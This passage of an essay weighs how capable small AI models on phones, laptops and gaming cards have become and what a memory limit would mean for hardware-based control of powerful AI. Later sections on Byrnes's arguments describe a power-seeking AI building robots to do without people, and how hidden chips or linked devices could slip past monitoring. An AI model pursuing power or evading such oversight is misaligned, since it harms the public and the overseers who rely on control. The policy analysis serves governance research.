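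The number of rules is a guess, and judgement may not break down into separate rules. If it does, finding the training text may be the harder problem, because experts seldom write down the hunches they act on.

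## How capable the models that fit on personal devices have become

Nobody has yet built Karpathy's cognitive core, but ordinary models that fit on personal devices have become much better. Most are open models, whose weights anyone can download. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is one way to compare them with data-centre models. It combines tests of science, coding and agent work (jobs in which a model uses tools over many steps) into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led in mid-June 2026 with 60 points, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). The index has gone through several versions, so scores from different months may not be strictly comparable.

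### Phones

The strongest open model for a phone is probably Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B, which came out in November 2026. PrismML made it by compressing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to ternary weights, which take up 5.9 GB. It runs on iPhones, but would nearly fill the memory available for weights on a 12 GB phone, even with every other app closed. A 16 GB phone has enough room.

The scores below come from PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*. The two Bonsai models are the same size and came out two months apart.

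| Test | Qwen3.8-27B, full precision | Bonsai 2 27B, September | Bonsai 2.5 27B, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| DeepSWE (harder software jobs) | 30.1 | 0 | 27 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| AppWorld (jobs that involve several apps) | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 87.6 | 83.8 | 83.0 |

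The September model was already good at contest problems, which are short, but did badly at long tasks. PrismML fixed most of this without using more memory, so the weakness came from how the company had compressed and trained the model, not from too little memory. These are PrismML's own figures, and nobody has published comparable ones for the model running on a phone.

Speed is a bigger problem than memory here. With 70 GB/s of memory bandwidth, the phone can generate at most 12 tokens a second, and models write a lot on hard tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged about 45,000 tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The phone would need over an hour to generate that many, and at 4 watts it would use more than a quarter of its battery. Speculative decoding would help. PrismML measured 204 tokens a second with a built-in version on an RTX 4090, whose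 bandwidth would otherwise allow about 170.

A phone therefore works better with a model that has fewer active weights. PrismML also offers smaller ternary models, with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights, and Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced uses at most 4 billion weights at a time. Apple's model has no published scores, so the best guide to what 4 billion active weights can do is a model made for laptops.

### Laptops

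Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November 2026 and designed it for Macs with at least 32 GB of memory. The model has 26.4 billion weights, of which 3.4 billion are active, and takes up about 20 GB (葉, 2026, *思維機器實驗室推開源模型 20GB容量支援地端運算*). *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) describes the model building a flight simulator on a laptop during a flight.

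The model saves memory by reusing layers. Each token passes through the middle 12 of the 24 layers three times, so the model does 48 layers of computation with 24 layers of weights. This works well on a device with spare computing power, but it doesn't save memory bandwidth, because the processor has to fetch those 12 layers again on each pass.

Artificial Analysis gave Inkling 2 Mini a score of 20 on the index and found that no model with as few active weights scored higher. So 20 is about the best score yet for a model with few enough active weights to suit a phone. That is a third of what Claude Fable 5 scored five months earlier.

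A 32 GB laptop can also hold Qwen3.8-27B, which scores far higher than Inkling 2 Mini but runs more slowly because it uses all 27 billion weights for every token. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 15 GB, so a laptop with 152 GB/s of memory bandwidth could generate about 10 tokens a second with it. The same laptop could generate 30 to 60 with Inkling 2 Mini, depending on whether that model's count of active weights includes the repeated passes.

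### Gaming cards and 128 GB machines

A 32 GB gaming card avoids that choice because its memory is fast. An RTX 5090 reads memory at about 1,800 GB/s, so it could run a 4-bit Qwen3.8-27B at about 120 tokens a second and generate 45,000 tokens in about six minutes.

Qwen3.8-27B scores 52 on the Intelligence Index when it reasons for as long as it can, according to Qubrid's *Qwen3.8 27B benchmarks*. In Alibaba's own tests, it scored 61.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software bugs, and 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, slightly more than PrismML measured. Qubrid says the model trails the leading models on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, two tests of expert knowledge and reasoning.

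Alibaba also released a much larger model from the same family, Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion weights. Qwen (2026), Alibaba's model team, lists the larger model on 12 August and the 27-billion-weight model on 14 August. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the larger model scored 58, which put it fifth overall. It has 89 times as many weights as the smaller model and scored six points higher.

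Users disagree about whether the small model deserves its score. In *Bench maxed*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one user complains that Alibaba set the model to think for a very long time by default, which raises its scores but uses extra time and tokens that the published table leaves out. Another replies that using it for 12 hours had been "life changing". Both could be right, because long thinking takes a few minutes on a gaming PC but would make the same model impractical on a phone.

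A 128 GB machine can hold much bigger models, though it is not clear that they are better. Thinking Machines' Inkling Small has 276 billion weights, 12 billion of them active. At 4 bits per weight it would take 138 GB, which is slightly too much. At 3 bits it would take 104 GB and fit, but lose some accuracy. It scored 40 on the index in July, well below Qwen3.8-27B. Its main advantage is speed, since the machine would read only 4.5 GB per token instead of 15. The company's next model in that class, Inkling 2 Small, has 594 billion weights and wouldn't fit even at 2 bits.

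The larger models should be ahead on factual recall. Li found that each tenfold increase in weights added about 16 points on obscure facts. The last column of the next table uses that rate to estimate how far each model would score below Qwen3.8-Max.

| Device | Model | Weights (active) | Size | Index | Expected recall of obscure facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B | 27 billion (all) | 5.9 GB | – | −31 points or worse |
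| 32 GB laptop | Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 billion (3.4) | 20 GB | 20 | −31 |
| 32 GB gaming card | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion (all) | 15 GB | 52 | −31 |
| 128 GB machine | Inkling Small | 276 billion (12) | 104 GB | 40 | −15 |
| Data centre | Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion (95) | 1,200 GB | 58 | 0 |

The sizes assume 4 bits per weight, except for Inkling Small, which is at 3 bits, and the two models whose makers published a size. Artificial Analysis probably tested the models at higher precision, so the versions that fit on personal devices may score slightly lower.

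The recall figures are estimates, with an error of about 8 points either way, and Li's study has drawn serious criticism. Benjamin and Lawrence reran it in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Li conceded the problems and said that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days. But in every analysis Benjamin and Lawrence ran, newer models of a given size still knew no more obscure facts than older ones, which is the finding that matters most here.

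A comparison of two Inkling models supports the same conclusion. The original Inkling, with 975 billion weights, scored 41 on the index, only one point more than Inkling Small. *Thinking machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*, from The Decoder, reports that the smaller model did better on GPQA Diamond (89% against 87%) and Humanity's Last Exam (32% against 30%), but worse on factual knowledge and agent tasks.

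### Epoch AI's 6 to 12 months

In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI measured how long the abilities of the best models take to reach a gaming PC. *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (Epoch AI, 2025) counts a model as fitting on a graphics card if the card's memory can hold the weights at 0.54 bytes each, a key-value cache for about 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB for other software. (A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.) This allows up to 40 billion weights on a 32 GB RTX 5090. Epoch AI set the limit at 28 billion for its 24 GB predecessor.

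Epoch AI then drew one trend line through the best scores of models that fit and another through the best scores of any model, and measured the average time between the two lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (which of two answers users prefer) | 12.4 months |

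LG's EXAONE 4.0, which has 32 billion weights, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024.

Epoch AI warns that the makers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. Consistent with that, the lag in the table is longest on LM Arena, where people ask whatever they like and a maker can't train on the questions in advance. However, the small models were improving faster there, gaining 125 points a year while the leading models gained 80. The other three measures overlap, because the Intelligence Index included both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

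The 8,000-token limit also affects how large a model fits. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would increase its allowance for the cache from 6.6 to 15 GiB and reduce the largest model that fits from 40 billion weights to about 25 billion. Newer models with smaller caches avoid most of this reduction.

Epoch AI had not repeated the study by late November 2026, but Qwen3.8-27B allows a rough check. According to yaroslavvb, no closed model had reached 51 points on the Intelligence Index before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 in August, so it was at most five and a half months behind closed models. That gap is slightly smaller than the 6.3 months of 2025, but the estimate rests on one model at its slowest setting.

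### How much of the delay comes from size

Part of the lag is unrelated to memory. Even open models too big for any personal device trail closed ones, because the leading companies keep their best methods and models to themselves. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Epoch AI, 2026) measures this gap on an index of many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model of any size and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

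Subtracting four months from the 6 to 12 leaves 2 to 8 months that might be due to size. This is approximate, because the studies covered different periods and defined catching up differently. If an open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one to catch up, the four months become six, and size might account for zero to six months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, overlaps better with the gaming-card study. It was three months, which leaves 3 to 9. Fitting on a gaming card therefore seems to set a model back by a few months, probably less than a year.

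The four-month estimate may be too low. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions the models' developers haven't seen, and that companies with closed models don't always release their best ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results with longer gaps of 6 to 7 months for hacking skills and about 7 months for working out furniture assembly from photographs. By contrast, AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* cites a Hugging Face report that puts open models only 2 to 5 months behind, though Hugging Face hosts open models and has an interest in their success.

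### The densing law

If a model half the size can soon do the same work, a phone doesn't need more memory to run better models. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast this happens. They define a model's capability density as:

density = effective size / actual size

The effective size is the number of weights that a standard reference model would need to get the same score. If a model with 4 billion weights does as well as a reference model with 12 billion would, its density is 3. They worked out effective sizes in three steps:

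1. They trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million weights, on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula for the loss L, which measures how badly a model predicts correct answers, given N weights and D training tokens: L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β).
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a test score, using larger models that were already well trained.
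3. For each model they wanted to rate, they worked backwards from its score to a loss, and from the loss to N, assuming that the reference model had trained on a trillion tokens.

Meta's first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By late 2024 the best models had reached about 3. Xiao and colleagues plotted the highest density achieved so far against time t in days and fitted a straight line to its logarithm:

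ln(density) = 0.0073t + B

Density therefore doubles every ln 2 / 0.0073 = 95 days. The paper's headline figure of 3.3 months is slightly longer because the quoted slope is rounded. That version covered 29 models. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 covered 51 models up to April 2025 and gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

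The direction of the trend is hard to dispute, but the rate is less certain than the fit suggests. All the reference models have fewer than a billion weights, so the effective size of a good model is extrapolated far beyond anything the team trained. Under the formula, a reference model trained on a trillion tokens also can't get its loss below b(10¹²)^(−β), however many weights it has. A real model trained on 15 trillion tokens can approach or pass that floor, and its effective size then rises towards infinity. Some of the measured growth therefore comes from more training data, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, and companies can't keep multiplying their training data for long.

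The tests also have limits. Xiao and colleagues used five public benchmarks and concede that some models may have been trained on the questions. They rated only base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions, and didn't count the tokens a model uses for reasoning. A small model that matches a large one by using ten times as many reasoning tokens would look denser, but it might be slower on a phone. Several of the team also work for ModelBest, which makes the MiniCPM models that rank among the densest. Benjamin and Lawrence call the paper "very suspect", though they haven't published their reasons.

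The law also measures model size in weights rather than bytes, so it leaves out the memory saved by quantisation. Those savings don't simply multiply with gains in density, because a model that stores more in each weight probably tolerates less loss of precision.

### Where the trend has to stop

Density can't keep doubling forever, because a weight holds only a few bits. If a weight holds 2 bits, the figure Allen-Zhu and Li measured, then a model needs at least K/2 weights to do a task that requires K bits of stored information, however good its training.

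That limit is close. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that an adult's knowledge of English takes up 12.5 million bits, which requires about 6 million weights. A model that started at 27 billion weights and halved in size every 3.5 months would reach that size in three and a half years, with room only for English. The knowledge in English Wikipedia is about 3 billion bits, which requires 1.5 billion weights. The same model would reach that size in about 15 months, so the trend must slow before then for any model meant to know what Wikipedia contains.

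Recall of obscure facts is the first ability to stop improving as density rises, and Li's measurements show no improvement in it at all. Scores on exams that mix knowledge with reasoning should stop improving next. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.6-27B beat its own 397-billion-weight model on every major coding benchmark, including 77.2 to 76.2 on SWE-bench Verified and 48.2 to 30.0 on SkillsBench, but the larger model won several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning. Puzzles and arithmetic need so little stored information that the limit hardly affects them.

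### A fixed target and a moving one

Enthusiasts for personal AI point out that the same hardware keeps getting more useful. Ahmad Osman, whose company helps people run their own models, once ran Llama 2 on his RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card from 2020. The same card now runs a 27-billion-weight Qwen model that he considers better than the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 (Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*).

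Sceptics point out that the best models are still enormous. Tunguz (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, which would need 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider K3 one of the first open models that can do many of the coding and agent tasks for which people pay to use closed models. If 27 billion weights were enough for everything customers want, nobody would pay to train and run a model a hundred times that size.

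Both descriptions are accurate, but the first is more relevant to general AI, because general AI is a fixed standard that doesn't rise as the best models improve. If a data-centre model reaches that standard, the record so far suggests that a gaming card could run an equally capable model about a year later, and a phone some time after that.

That inference works only if the last abilities to arrive are the kind that small models have been good at catching up on. If they depend on broad knowledge, the delay could be much longer. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can learn an unfamiliar job over several weeks, which is the ability Byrnes and Cannell disagree about.

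### Will GLM-5.2's abilities fit on a 32 GB card?

In mid-2026 Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 within about 18 months, an estimate he called conservative. GLM-5.2 was then one of the strongest open models. It has 744 billion weights, 40 billion of them active, and takes up about 370 GB at 4 bits per weight. That is too much for the card, so Osman meant a new model of similar ability, not a compressed GLM-5.2.

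The densing law gives a similar date. Getting from 744 billion weights to the 40 billion that fit on the card takes log₂(744/40) = 4.2 halvings, which is 15 months at 3.5 months per halving.

On the Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June and Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 two months later, in August. Density can't have doubled nearly five times in that period. More likely, GLM-5.2 was never close to the maximum density for its time, because its makers wanted to build the best model they could, not the smallest. Some of the gap may also come from Qwen3.8-27B's long thinking, or from tuning to the index's benchmarks.

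Alibaba's model takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, which is too big for the card, but PrismML's compressed 5.9 GB version kept 94% of the original's score on SWE-bench Verified. A 4-bit version should lose less. The forecast has therefore probably come true more than a year early for coding and agent work.

Models that fit on personal devices will probably never match the knowledge of GLM-5.2. Li estimates that a model with 40 billion weights would score about 20 points lower than GLM-5.2 on obscure facts, and newer models of that size haven't been closing the gap. At 2 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 can store up to 186 GB of facts. If it has learned even a fifth of that, no model could hold the same knowledge in 32 GB of memory.

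## What a memory limit would mean for controlling powerful AI

Most plans for controlling powerful AI depend on finding and watching large amounts of hardware. A memory limit that kept general AI off personal devices would make those plans much easier to carry out.

### How governments can control AI through hardware

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of power and come from very few factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides controlling them into three tasks: monitoring the chips in known data centres, tracking every new chip from the factory, and finding hidden chips. In a known data centre, inspectors can install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work to check what the operator has declared, and they can cut the power as a last resort.

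Finding hidden chips is the first part of control to become difficult as the number of chips shrinks. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The cooling units for 1,000 H100s look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards out of their analysis.

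### Thresholds in laws and proposals

Most limits are based on the number of operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes later fine-tuning. New York and Illinois also have laws on the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

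A model for a personal device can stay far below such a threshold. Training takes about six FLOPs per weight per token, so training 27 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about a fortieth of California's threshold. The same model would also fall below the 10²⁵ threshold in a draft federal bill, which the Trump adviser David Sacks described in a post reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Legislators could set a lower threshold, but the Center for Data Innovation warns in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that too broad a definition would burden fairly harmless models.

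Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar define the AI they want to ban by its abilities. Their bill covers any system that can match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office. That would include a general AI running on a phone, but the definition wouldn't help anyone detect it.

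One US rule already in force sets a threshold for memory bandwidth. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, covers exports of AI chips to China and Macau and doesn't affect devices that people already own. The government will consider applications to export a chip case by case if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. Total processing performance is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 has about 15,800. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank IAPS, explains that more bandwidth helps a chip train larger models and run mixtures of experts. Exporters must also state how much memory is packaged with the chip, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

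The most detailed treaty proposal also limits memory capacity. It comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs and require approval for those above 10²². Any linked group of AI chips with more arithmetic capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The memory limit, 1,280 GB, is meant to stop people from splitting a forbidden training run among many small clusters.

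Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in other treaty proposals, including *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, which also limit how fast a group of chips can calculate.

| Law or proposal | Limit |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Duties above 10²⁶ operations of training |
| US export rule | Case-by-case review below 21,000 total processing performance and 6,500 GB/s |
| Draft federal bill | "Frontier" models start at 10²⁵ FLOPs of training |
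| *Keep the Future Human* | Ban above 10²⁷ FLOPs of training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| *A Narrow Path* | Ban above 10²⁷ FLOPs of training or 10¹⁹ FLOP/s; licence above 10²⁵ or 10¹⁷ |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOPs of training; monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s or 1,280 GB |

Personal devices fall below all of these limits. By the chip figures used earlier, 40 gaming cards have as much arithmetic capacity as 16 H100s and exactly as much memory, so even that many could stay within the strictest limit.

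The treaty's memory limit lies between the rival estimates of what a general AI needs. The estimate based on synapses, 59 TB, is 46 times the limit, while Byrnes's estimate, 10 GB, is less than a hundredth of it. The treaty would therefore cover any machine that could store a brain's worth of synapses, but not a PC with only enough memory for Byrnes's estimate of what a person knows.

The limits would also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the arithmetic needed to train an AI of a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to one gaming card in about three and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, so their treaty also restricts research into more efficient AI.

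### Why Byrnes thinks general AI would be ungovernable

Some people hope that regulation, monitoring and self-interest will stop anyone from building dangerous general AI. Byrnes finds this more plausible if the AI needs thousands of high-end chips than if it needs one gaming PC. By early 2023 Nvidia had apparently sold about 130,000 RTX 4090 cards, mostly to individuals. If one of those cards is enough, he argues, general AI will be "abundant and ungovernable" without something like totalitarian surveillance. He isn't much interested in whether a 1995 computer would also be enough, because the political problem would be the same.

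Hardware needs would also affect what an AI could do without people. Byrnes imagines one that wants power and can build robots from salvaged parts. If a single gaming graphics card can control a robot, the AI might be able to manage without human industry. If each robot needs 10,000 high-end chips, the AI would depend on people to keep the factories and power stations running, and would have a reason to keep those people alive.

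One objection to Byrnes's argument is that bigger systems will always be stronger, so if a gaming PC can run a human-level AI, a data centre can run a far more capable one, and its owners can keep the smaller systems in check. Byrnes replies that this confuses relative capability with absolute capability.

Suppose a criminal has an AI on a gaming PC and a government has a much stronger one. If the two AIs play chess, the government's wins, even if the criminal's is also very good. But if the criminal's AI can design a deadly virus and explain how to make it, the government's stronger AI doesn't make the virus any less deadly. The stronger AI helps only if someone has used it to prepare, for example by developing vaccines or screening DNA orders.

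Byrnes doubts that the owners of strong AIs would prepare well enough. They might fail to coordinate, find that defence is much harder than attack, or not try. He compares the situation to gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them. He thinks this research should be banned. Many clever people and powerful institutions could work on the problem, but most don't.

Other critics say that only the first general AIs matter. They say these will probably be so inefficient that they need the largest data centres, and that by the time anyone has shrunk them, friendly AIs will be available to advise on what to do. Byrnes thinks the first general AI could come from a start-up or university, because people do far more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones. Even if it comes from a huge data centre, he doesn't think people should put off planning for what follows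 in the hope of good advice later.

His answer about absolute capability is convincing for pandemics, where one success can be enough, but weaker for hacking, where a defender with a better AI can find and fix many of the same flaws first.

### If dangerous AI needs a data centre

Byrnes's argument fails if memory limits keep AI on personal devices well below the level at which it would be dangerous by itself. A thief who stole a powerful model would then also need a data centre to run it. Governments could concentrate on the companies that own data centres, and people could use whatever AI they liked on their phones.

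*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a model of how abilities spread that partly supports this view. In it, cheaper chips and better algorithms have two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys better performance. The biggest spenders benefit from this too, so they usually discover new abilities first and stay ahead as older ones spread.

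Pilz and colleagues argue that overseeing the biggest spenders can address the worst risks "at least for a time". It also gives defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability spreads. Without a memory limit, that time could be short, since Epoch AI found that models running on a gaming card trailed the leading models by only 6 to 12 months. Pilz and colleagues modelled the cost of training, but publishing a model's weights removes that cost for everyone else. The main remaining barrier is then the cost of running the model, and a memory limit could give defenders years more to prepare.

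Pilz and colleagues discuss two cases in which the lead also matters less. On some tasks, improving a model beyond a certain point can add little, which lets smaller developers catch up. And some technologies may favour attack so strongly that a better model can't provide a defence. For example, even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model.

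An AI can also be dangerous without being general. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, took only about 10²⁰ FLOPs to train, and they think similar tools could help someone develop biological weapons. A gaming card running at half its rated speed could do that much arithmetic in three days. A memory limit on general AI would not stop tools like these.

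### Getting around a memory limit

A determined user could add memory to a PC, and many desktops can hold 100 GB, Byrnes's upper bound. At 50 GB/s, reading a 100 GB model takes two seconds per token, so a 10,000-token chain of reasoning takes five and a half hours. That is too slow for a conversation or a fast-moving cyberattack, but someone planning a crime over several months could run four such chains a day. Byrnes also accepted slower speeds in his forecast, giving an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run a human-level AI at a fifth of human speed or faster.

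Being willing to wait helps much less when the model is the size of a brain. A PC with enough drives could store the model's 59 terabytes, but if the drives delivered 14 GB/s in total, each token would take 70 minutes and 10,000 tokens would take 16 months.

Linking devices also gets around the memory limit on each one. If each machine holds a few of a model's layers, it only has to send tens of kilobytes per token to the next, which an ordinary home network can handle. The machines work in turn, so linking them adds memory without making a single answer faster. Ten mini-PCs with 128 GB each have 1,280 GB in total, exactly what the proposed treaty allows. They could just about hold the 1,200 GB of Qwen3.8-Max, though the model would need slightly more compression to leave room for a cache. Generating each token requires reading about 48 GB, so machines with about 300 GB/s of bandwidth could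 produce six tokens a second.

Phones are much harder to link on the scale of a brain. Holding 59 terabytes would take about 15,000 phones at 4 GB each. If each phone in turn took 57 milliseconds to read its share and 50 more to pass the result over the internet, generating one token would take nearly half an hour.

But general AI would not have to run on phones. About 740 H100s have 59 terabytes of memory between them and would draw about 0.7 megawatts, well below the size at which satellites reliably find a data centre. So even if the synapse count is the right guide to how much memory general AI needs, it could run in a building that looks like a supermarket from above. Governments would have to rely on tracking the chips from the factory, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of existing AI chips have no known owner.

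Training a model is a much higher barrier than running one. At half its rated speed, a gaming card would take about 80 years to do 10²⁴ FLOPs. Training also takes more memory, often about 16 bytes per weight compared with half a byte to run a 4-bit model, because the program keeps precise copies of the weights and records of recent changes to them. But only one developer has to train the model. Byrnes expects the weights of a general AI to end up on the dark web sooner or later, and thinks fine-tuning it would be nearly as risky as training a new one while needing far less computing.

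He also suspects that future AIs might need much less computation to train. Raising a person to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of that engineer's work. He cites an estimate that this ratio could be several hundred million for language models. If a general AI learned as efficiently as a person, people could both train and run it on untraceable hardware.

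### Controlling the supply of memory

Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to monitor the production of both this memory and the processors. This could be effective because a memory shortage limits how many AI chips anyone can build. The think tank IFP calculates that if the supply of high-bandwidth memory is fixed, every 100,000 H200 chips made for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

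Phones and ordinary PCs use other kinds of DRAM, which would be much harder to control. If the 953 million phones that IDC forecasts for 2027 have 8 GB each on average, they will contain 7.6 million terabytes, enough to hold about 130,000 models of 59 terabytes each. A small cut in total production would still leave enough memory for many such models, so governments would have to limit the memory in each device, and perhaps register the sale of large modules.

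A limit on device memory would be useful only if general AI needs somewhat more memory than ordinary people do. If 10 GB is enough, a limit would come too late, because hundreds of millions of existing devices have that much. A limit would be unnecessary if general AI takes 59 terabytes, since no personal device comes close to that. It could make a difference if the requirement is between about 100 GB and a few terabytes, but people could still get around it by linking several legal machines together.

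A cap on memory per device, such as 64 GB, would most hurt people who edit video, run large simulations or use AI privately at home. A cut in total memory production would hurt many more people. The 2026 shortage raised the cost of cheap phones most in proportion to their price, and a deliberate shortage would probably do the same. The data centres that governments most want to control could still outbid everyone else for memory.
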